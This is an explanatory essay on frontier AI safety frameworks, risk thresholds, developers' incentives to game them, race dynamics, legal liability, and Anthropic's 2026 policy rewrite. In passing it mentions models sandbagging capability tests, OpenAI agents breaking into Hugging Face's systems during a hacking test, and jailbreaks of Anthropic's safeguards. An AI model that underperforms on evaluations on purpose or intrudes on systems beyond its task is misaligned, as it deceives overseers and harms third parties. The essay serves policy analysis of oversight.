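# Will AI developers push against risk thresholds, and can legal liability stop them?

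## Risk thresholds and legal liability: the basics

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks in which they promise to test new models for dangerous abilities and to act on what they find. These frameworks rely on risk thresholds, which are levels of risk, or of some proxy for risk, above which the developer must act by adding safeguards, limiting who can use the model or stopping work on it. The harms in question are very large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as "severe" only if it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

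A framework is mostly a company's promise about its own conduct. The company writes the rule, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it stands to lose money if the results are bad. Legal liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, puts pressure on the company from outside, because a court imposes it.

### Where safety frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In late 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six of the other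 eight as having published nothing (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI on its own devices.

The last firm count is twelve, which may well be too low now because California and the European Union have introduced legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a separate compliance document for these requirements. The policies also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

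### The four parts of a threshold rule

A threshold rule must specify what the developer measures, where the cutoff is, who decides whether a model has crossed it, and what happens if it has. OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is a good example because a model has crossed its cutoff.

OpenAI uses automated tests to estimate a model's ability to attack computer systems. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the dangerous level. When the company wants more evidence, it adds "deep dives", in which human experts probe the model or outside organizations run longer studies.

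OpenAI defines its two levels of hacking risk, High and Critical, without numbers. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many", so two honest experts could look at the same test logs and disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of developers, found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

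If a model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI must have suitable security while developing it and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. If a model crosses the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level. OpenAI therefore sets its own conditions for resuming development. At either level, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do so only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

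The decision starts with the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Test scores inform the finding but do not determine it, because the framework allows "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI uses an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests the model or checks the company's risk assessment, only when it thinks a release warrants one and a suitable one is available. OpenAI tightened its safety reviews later in 2026, but *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's description of the new process, includes the same two committees.

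OpenAI applied the rule to a model named Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, it was rewriting the framework itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared the threshold crossed and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The company therefore supplied all four parts of the rule and judged its own compliance.

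Outsiders have trouble checking such verdicts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

### Compute, capability and risk

OpenAI's cyber rule is a capability threshold, which defines danger by what a model can do. A developer or government could instead base a threshold on computing power or on risk itself.

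A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Unlike most quantities in this field, compute is easy to measure and outsiders can check it. But it is a poor measure of danger. Although larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed cutoff misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, concludes that compute works at best as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

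Cutoffs at the other end limit risk in the strict sense, stated as a probability together with a size of harm. Specialists often use "risk threshold" only for this kind. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This is the most direct approach, since the chance of disaster is what everyone cares about. But aviation regulators have decades of flights to count and failures that engineers understand. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted catastrophes, and an estimate would have to account for what attackers try, what defenders do and how the public uses the model. A developer that promised to keep the yearly chance of disaster below one in a million could not reliably tell whether it had done so.

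Capability thresholds became the most common kind because a model's capabilities are more closely related to the danger than the size of its training run, and developers can test for them today, which they cannot do for the probability of catastrophe. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks of March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that testing a model alone misses part of the risk, because the danger of a capability also depends on who has access to it and what defences exist.

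Experts outside the companies see much the same trade-offs. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 specialists responded to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. They disagreed about the role of compute thresholds, which some praised as easy to verify and others called easy to game, but they widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system is unacceptably risky. They also generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves. The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and the researchers admit that the questions may have nudged respondents towards assuming they were.

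### Thresholds that trigger safeguards and thresholds that stop work

What happens when a model crosses a threshold matters at least as much as what the threshold measures. OpenAI's High level triggers safeguards, and the company can keep developing the model and sell it once the protections are in place. This adds cost and delay, and some customers will find the product more annoying to use. OpenAI's Critical level is a shutdown threshold, which means the developer must stop training or using the model, at least until set safeguards exist. The company can then lose the product altogether for a period that nobody can predict.

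METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting development and eight had conditions for halting release. Amazon promised to hold back a release but not to stop development, and the documents from Cohere, Nvidia and xAI had neither condition. These commitments usually depend on whether safeguards are available. Meta, for example, promised to stop development if a model reached its critical level and the company could not mitigate the danger.

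A red line is stricter still. Schuett and colleagues, who note that the term has no generally accepted definition, use it for a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it. By this definition, OpenAI's Critical level is not a red line, because work can resume once safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI decided they were for Astra.

### Elicitation, and why absence is hard to show

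All of this depends on tests, and the results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the ability, but it may also fail because its safety training makes it refuse, because it lacks the right software tools or enough time, or because the instructions are badly worded. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. Even then, the company treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

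This makes a successful test stronger evidence than a failed one. A single success is enough to show that a model has a capability, as when OpenAI's experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser, chain them together and run commands on the host computer. But suppose a model has a dangerous ability that each attempt by the testers has only a 5% chance of bringing out. Twenty independent attempts will all fail about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), and the testers need 59 attempts to push the chance of missing the ability below 5%. Even this assumes that their method can bring the ability out. If it can't, repeating it won't help. The model might also hold back on purpose, known as sandbagging, for which OpenAI's framework prescribes either better elicitation or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

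Successes can be misleading too, though less often. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor.

Because of this asymmetry, it matters a lot what a rule requires when the evidence is unclear. If a threshold counts as crossed only once somebody has demonstrated the capability, a developer has more freedom the less its testers find. If it counts as crossed whenever the developer cannot rule the capability out, weak testing leaves the restrictions in place. OpenAI's framework is closer to the first approach. When a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. But in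 August 2026, OpenAI took its first precautions because it could not rule the capability out, more than three weeks before it was ready to say that Astra had crossed the threshold.

### The legal vocabulary

The law can influence a developer before or after harm occurs. Rules that apply before harm require a company to take steps such as publishing a framework, submitting to an audit or stopping a training run. The standard punishment for breaking them is a civil penalty, a fine that is due whether or not anyone was hurt. A lawsuit comes after harm. Someone who has suffered a loss sues for damages, which is money to compensate for the loss, and must show that the defendant is responsible. Liability therefore deters a company only if its managers take the possibility of a lawsuit seriously before any harm occurs.

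In most suits over accidents, the victim has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in 1947. Under his test, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden B was smaller than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L, or B < P × L. Suppose an extra round of testing costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. The testing saves $10 million in expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent under Hand's test. Courts rarely have such precise figures, and in practice the two sides argue over what a reasonable developer would have known and done. A company's safety framework could be evidence for either side, depending on whether the company followed it.

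Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm its activity or product caused, however careful it was. Courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, and in a modified form to defective products. A demolition firm that follows every precaution still pays for the neighbour's cracked wall. The victim must still prove the damage and its cause, but an AI developer held to this standard could not avoid liability by showing that its tests were thorough and found no problems.

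Punitive damages are money awarded beyond compensation for the victim's loss, to punish or deter. American courts generally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, not for ordinary mistakes.

Lawsuits have two important gaps. First, a defendant may be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay all the damages a court could award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework describes would put many companies in that position. The second gap is the near miss, an event that did little harm but showed that far greater harm was possible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could in principle sue for its own losses. Nobody can sue over the much worse attack that the same abilities might have produced, but a rule that applies before harm occurs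 can penalize the lapse itself.

### The two questions

A company that dislikes the consequence of a threshold can make its models safer or find a way around the rule. Threshold gaming means avoiding the consequence without removing the danger, for example by testing less rigorously, interpreting a vague word like "many" in the company's favor, or rewriting the cutoff as a model approaches it. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, on purpose or not, to stay below a threshold. They gave this opinion in 2024, before any developer had declared a model to be over a threshold like Critical. Will developers push against their thresholds when a lot of money depends on the result? If so, would the prospect of paying for the harm change what they do?

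## The case that developers will push against thresholds

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies, thinks developers have already started pushing against their thresholds and will continue to. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher blames not negligent staff but a system in which companies write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance, while any company that slows down falls behind its competitors. She cites Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy and has described this pressure from the inside.

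When METR first described these policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it hoped that widespread adoption would make a catastrophe much less likely, but it also predicted that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks.

### Why a threshold creates pressure

The argument has four premises: more capable models are worth more, the burdens of crossing a threshold arrive all at once, rivals gain when a developer pauses, and developers judge for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold.

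The abilities that make an AI model more valuable are often the same ones that make it dangerous. A model that finds flaws in a company's software is useful to the company and to anyone who wants to attack it. As Gallagher recounts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that the way AI companies are funded leaves them little choice but to pursue this value. Training runs cost billions of dollars, and the investors and computing providers behind them won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. A company that defies them loses the resources it needs to stay at the frontier. So even a company that starts out caring mainly about safety comes under pressure to maximize profit, and Hermle and Leicht expected companies to discard their safety policies easily once those policies became inconvenient.

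A developer's obligations stay the same as its model improves, then jump when the developer finds that the model has crossed a threshold, so the burden comes all at once. A model just under the threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just over it, but the difference to the company can be enormous.

A pause also hurts a developer more if competitors keep working. Customers who can't buy the paused model will buy another, and the developer's model may be out of date by the time it is released. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that his company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

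Finally, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that stands to lose if it has. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that final authority typically rests with executives, and that seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, whose job in other industries is to check that managers follow the company's own procedures. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that developers have an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. Even people who are trying to be honest can produce such estimates through motivated reasoning, in which they find better arguments for the conclusion they want. It can lead them to underestimate the model's capabilities or overestimate the safeguards.

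### Five ways to push

A developer that tests a model during training can keep its score just below the cutoff. As the score gets close, the developer can end the run, or train less on the tested skill and more on everything else. If many developers did this, their reported scores would show bunching, an unnatural cluster just below the cutoff. If the test tracks the danger well, staying below the cutoff does make the model safer, and the rule has worked. The developer is gaming the test when it holds down the score while the danger keeps growing, for instance by training the model to fail the known test problems as it gets better at real attacks.

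A developer can also run weak tests. Good elicitation takes skilled staff, computing power and time that the company could spend on its product, and better testing is more likely to produce results the company doesn't want. Leicht, in *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, counts "structural incentives favouring less helpful evals" among the problems that threaten the role of AI testing in policy. Testers could make fewer attempts, leave out a software tool or give up when the model refuses. But tests can be weak without intent to deceive. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) concedes that testers may significantly underestimate a model because they don't know the best prompts or supporting software. A team working to a deadline can therefore miss a capability even if it runs every test it planned and reports the results truthfully.

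Developers can read vague rules narrowly. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects complaints that companies define their capability levels too loosely for observers to agree on what they mean. One example is the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", which OpenAI's 2023 framework used for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It is unclear whether the assistance must be better than a search engine's, a textbook's or a helpful chemist's. People can sincerely hold either a strict or a loose reading, but a company that likes the result of its first reading has little reason to look for another, so it will tend to question only the readings whose results it dislikes. The British government has recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Such definitions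 would leave much less room for narrow readings.

If no interpretation of the rule helps, the company can rewrite it, since it owns the document. It may have good reasons to do so, because the early thresholds were partly guesswork and a company should replace a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the companies had learned something or were backsliding. The timing makes this harder to judge, because a company learns most about a threshold when one of its models gets close to it, which is also when the company has most to gain from loosening it.

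The remaining option is to admit that the model has crossed the threshold and rely on an exception. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals is one example, and other developers have similar ones. Google DeepMind compares its models with "widely available" ones, Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". There is a real argument for such clauses, because if attackers can already get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, withholding a second one prevents little harm. But when every developer measures itself against the others, one company's lapse lowers the standard for all of them, and each can truthfully say that it added very little risk.

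Of the five ways to push against a threshold, only stopping just below it has to be deliberate. Developers can run weak tests, read thresholds narrowly, revise them or make exceptions while believing the reasons they give. Developers who make many uncertain judgments, and would like most of them to come out the same way, can therefore push against thresholds without being dishonest.

### A worked example

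Suppose that a developer must stop work on any model that scores 100 or more on a test of hacking ability. Its new model has a true ability of 102. The test is noisy, so scores spread around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Declaring a crossing would cost the developer $8 billion. (All these figures are invented.)

With an honest test, the expected score is 102, which is 0.4 standard deviations above the cutoff. The chance of scoring 100 or more is then about 66%, so even an honest developer fails to detect the crossing about a third of the time. If the testers use weaker elicitation, the expected score might fall to 96, though the model would be just as dangerous. The chance of reaching 100 would then be about 21%, because noise would have to add at least 0.8 standard deviations. The developer's expected cost would fall from $5.2 billion to $1.7 billion,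 a saving of about $3.5 billion.

The developer could get much the same result from a full-strength test by rerunning it after a bad score. Suppose it reruns the test up to twice and accepts the first score below 100. It will then declare a crossing only if all three scores reach 100, which happens about 28% of the time (0.655 cubed). Rerunning the test only after bad scores biases the result, even though rerunning a test after a surprising result is normal scientific practice.

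Developers are most tempted to push against a threshold when a model is close to it. Taking one point off the expected score saves the developer about $600 million for the model in the example, but only about $150,000 for a model with a true ability of 80, which would almost never score 100 anyway. A long record of careful testing on weaker models could therefore be poor evidence of how a developer will behave when a model nears the threshold.

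A safety margin would help, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends leaving conservative margins when making decisions. If the developer had to stop at a score of 90 instead of 100, the weakly tested model would still trigger the rule 88% of the time. But a model with a true ability of 90, well short of the dangerous level, would trigger it half the time even when tested honestly. Developers could fairly complain about these false alarms, which would give them a new reason to ask for a looser rule.

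### Two developers in a race

Now suppose the developer has a rival with an equally capable model. For simplicity, this example leaves out the test noise. Each company can either hold back, by declaring the crossing and stopping, or push, by avoiding the declaration and releasing the model. The $8 billion cost of holding back alone consists of $3 billion from the delay and $5 billion from customers who leave. The rival gains $4 billion from those customers.

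An accident with either model would hurt both companies, perhaps because of a public backlash or an emergency law. Call each company's expected loss from such an accident c, and assume that c is the same whether one company releases its model or both do, since one model is enough to cause the accident. The developer's results, in billions of dollars, are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival pushes |
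|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | −3 | −8 − c |
| **Developer pushes** | 4 − c | −c |

If the rival pushes, the developer does better by pushing too, however large c is, because the danger exists either way and holding back only adds an $8 billion loss. If the rival holds back, the developer should hold back too only if −3 is better than 4 − c, that is, if c is more than $7 billion.

When c is below $3 billion, both companies push and neither regrets it. When c is between $3 billion and $7 billion, they face a prisoner's dilemma: both push, even though both would be better off if they held back. When c is above $7 billion, each holds back only if the other does. If an accident would cost each company $100 billion, c reaches $7 billion when the chance of an accident is 7%.

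Even when c is above $7 billion, a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival will hold back too with a probability of at least 8/(1 + c), where c is in billions of dollars. This minimum is 73% when c is $10 billion. A developer has trouble knowing whether its rival is holding back, because a weak test looks much like a strong one from outside.

Researchers disagree about which kind of game the AI race is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which is about states rather than companies, describes a shift among some researchers from seeing the race as a prisoner's dilemma to seeing it as a "trust dilemma". In a trust dilemma, racing is so dangerous for everyone that mutual restraint is the rational choice.

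Real companies can also watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the leading company's AI model gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may settle into either racing or pacing (staying level with safety research). If it is high, only pacing is stable. This is more hopeful than the one-shot game, where holding back alone never benefits a company. In the continuous model, a company can benefit from pausing because its rival, which also wants to avoid the disaster, then has a reason to slow down.

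However, the risk has to be quite high before this works. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing together is worth at least as much to the companies as racing together only if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where λ is the effective rate of disaster from racing, α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both companies race, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year when both race, and that safety research moves at half of top speed. Racing together is then more profitable unless it carries a disaster risk of at least 5% a year. Most of the public would presumably want the companies to slow down well before that, but the companies in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies cared about the wider losses too. They also find that secrecy makes it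 harder, because a company that can hide its progress until release can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

In a laboratory version of the AI race, people seemed more likely to take risks after their rivals did. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. For a player who was level in the race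 and had just played Safe, the opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds of switching to Unsafe by about 80%.

Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These findings come from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, and a player's stakes are very different from a company's. Still, the experiment is some evidence that people in a race respond more to what their rival does than to how dangerous the race is.

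### Where the argument could fail

The argument is weak when declaring a crossing costs the developer little. Suppose the developer can block hacking requests and keep selling the rest of the model, so a crossing costs $200 million instead of $8 billion. Weak testing then saves about $90 million, which may not be enough to justify it. The incentive to test weakly is therefore much stronger at a threshold that triggers a shutdown than at one that triggers modest safeguards.

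Replacing the cliff with a gradual rise in costs would also reduce the pressure. If the developer's costs rose steadily from nothing at a score of 80 to $8 billion at a score of 120, the same weak test would save it $1.2 billion instead of $3.5 billion. But developers would then have some temptation to use weak tests on a much wider range of models.

Fear of exposure could outweigh the savings from deliberately weak tests. If there is a 20% chance that the public finds out, weak tests stop being profitable once exposure would cost the developer more than about $18 billion, which is a few percent of the value of a company worth hundreds of billions. The staff who run the tests know how hard they tried, and they can resign or talk to journalists. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public ratings, particularly when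 their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

But the risk of exposure deters only what people recognise as cheating. If a team rushed a test or chose a generous interpretation in good faith, there is no wrongdoing for anyone to confess or leak. Reputation is therefore a better defence against fraud than against motivated reasoning, which is all that most ways of pushing against a threshold require.

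Customers provide some protection, since they want reliable products. A bank won't buy an AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems. But thresholds mostly concern harm to third parties, and customers have much less reason to pay extra or wait longer for a model that criminals can't use against someone else.

Fear of an accident can hold a developer back even if its rival pushes, provided that the developer would suffer more from its own accident than from its rival's. If the race also includes an expected loss s that falls only on the company whose model causes the harm, such as damages or lost customers, holding back alone makes sense once s is more than $8 billion. Leaders who care about the victims as well as the money will hold back at a lower s, and so will a developer with a long lead, since its customers have no better alternative.

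The biggest gap in the argument is that a developer can also respond to a threshold by making its model safer. *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay by someone who helped refine the idea, argues that even preliminary policies reduce risk, because they make protective measures urgent and make a pause more likely if those measures aren't ready in time. The worked example partly supports this. With an honest test, the developer's expected cost is $5.2 billion, so it would gain by paying any price up to that for advance safeguards that removed any need to stop. But weak testing lowers the expected cost to $1.7 billion, so a developer willing to test weakly will pay only that much for safeguards.

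OpenAI's handling of Astra is consistent with this. The company took some early precautions, but it declared the threshold crossed and approved the safeguards on the same day. A company is under the most pressure to push against a threshold when the safeguards cost more than it would lose by gaming the threshold, or when nobody yet knows how to build the safeguards.

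## The case that hard thresholds are the wrong tool

Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, having worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He thinks the company was approaching thresholds that required safeguards nobody knew how to build. In his personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that promising to stop work at a threshold makes a company worse at judging whether it has reached it. He would prefer that the company replace some of its promises with more reporting.

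### Pressure on the people who judge

Karnofsky was worried about two thresholds in Anthropic's old policy. A model would cross the first if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the second if it could dramatically speed up AI research. Most people took the policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching these capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect was similar.

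In practice, then, these were shutdown thresholds. Karnofsky writes that declaring that one had been crossed could have been "extremely damaging to the company" with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

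His account of the pressure is fairly strong evidence because he saw the process from inside and it doesn't flatter his employer, though it does support the change he wanted. His verdict on the calls is weaker evidence because he could have shared in any motivated reasoning and outsiders can't rerun the assessments. The calls were certainly getting harder. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic announced in its log of updates, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that its newest model had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

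Karnofsky thinks the old rule also distorted the work on safeguards. Staff could pursue long shots that would probably waste their effort, or improve security gradually and hope the rule didn't apply soon. He also warns that people who find a rule unreasonable tend to follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

### The grey zone

METR's original proposal assumed that a developer would know when its models had become dangerous and could then raise the alarm. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold, and he gives biological weapons as an example. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

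Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for cases where a developer can't show that risk is low, but hasn't shown that it is high either. Anthropic (2026) explained why it is hard to get out of this zone when it announced the new policy. Its models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can't argue that the models are harmless. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials are better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

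The case for a company pausing unilaterally is weaker in the grey zone. A pause does the most good if it persuades governments and rivals that the danger is real, and a company in the grey zone can't yet prove that. Karnofsky expects that outsiders would think the company was raising a false alarm, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future situation, but he doubts that anyone can specify that situation in advance.

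However, the grey zone is also where a developer most needs a rule, because ambiguous evidence leaves the most room for motivated reasoning. A developer that waits for convincing proof may also run a dangerous model for a long time. Anthropic did better with biology by adding the protections while it was still uncertain. It could do so because those protections were feasible and didn't require a shutdown.

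### What thresholds achieved at Anthropic

Karnofsky counts the ASL-3 protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, as a partial success for the old policy. Anthropic's researchers built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs, largely because of pressure from the policy. Making them work took many teams. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep their running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who sold access to the models had to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes that without a policy much like this one, only some teams would have prioritized the work, and the protection would have been weak.

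He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and some outsiders doubt that it achieved much. In a comment on the essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that getting past any model's protections would take about ten hours of work. Other commenters replied that his main example concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had not claimed to protect against. One person who had broken the biology protections put the work at roughly 40 person-hours and said that Anthropic had since fixed the flaw. Even 40 hours is little for a determined group, though repeated attempts give Anthropic more chances to notice them.

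The policy had mixed results on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes large model files harder to steal. But employees disagreed about the goal. Some thought the company was trying to stop even its own skilled engineers from stealing a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met anyway. He worries that the focus on model theft drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

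Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running, where he gets a faster time by trying for a personal record than a world record. The jailbreak goal was hard but possible, whereas the goals for the higher thresholds "were not close to achievable".

This is one company's experience, as told by someone who helped run the policy. It also leaves open which part of the policy led staff to cooperate. Karnofsky thinks they did so mainly because everyone knew leadership had publicly backed the goal. But the old policy would also have delayed models if the protections weren't ready, so the jailbreak work could equally be evidence that a hard threshold works when the safeguards are feasible.

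### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections. Defences strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves are now only a recommendation for the industry, one that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

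Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in the most likely kind of race, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

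Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safeguards, which Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks other companies already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

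Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, but none of the revisions restored the old commitment. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. Other revisions let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it a say over who conducts them.

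Anthropic also kept rewriting its thresholds, including the one for automated AI research. Under February's definition, a model crossed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Since May, a model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people. This looks like a higher bar, though Anthropic says it made the change to track the threat better. Either these definitions are hard to write even when no shutdown depends on them, or the remaining consequences of crossing a threshold still create some pressure to change it.

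### The charge of a broken promise

Critics of the rewrite mostly don't argue that Anthropic should have kept the old rule. Habryka called that rule "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it. They object that the company benefited from a promise and then withdrew it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that people relied on the old policy when deciding whether to support the company, and that breaking it makes future agreements among AI companies and governments harder. He thinks Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent".

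Anthropic's defenders point out that the policy always allowed revisions. An early version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. A later one said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent protections. Karnofsky adds that he never saw a unilateral pause as a main purpose of these policies, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

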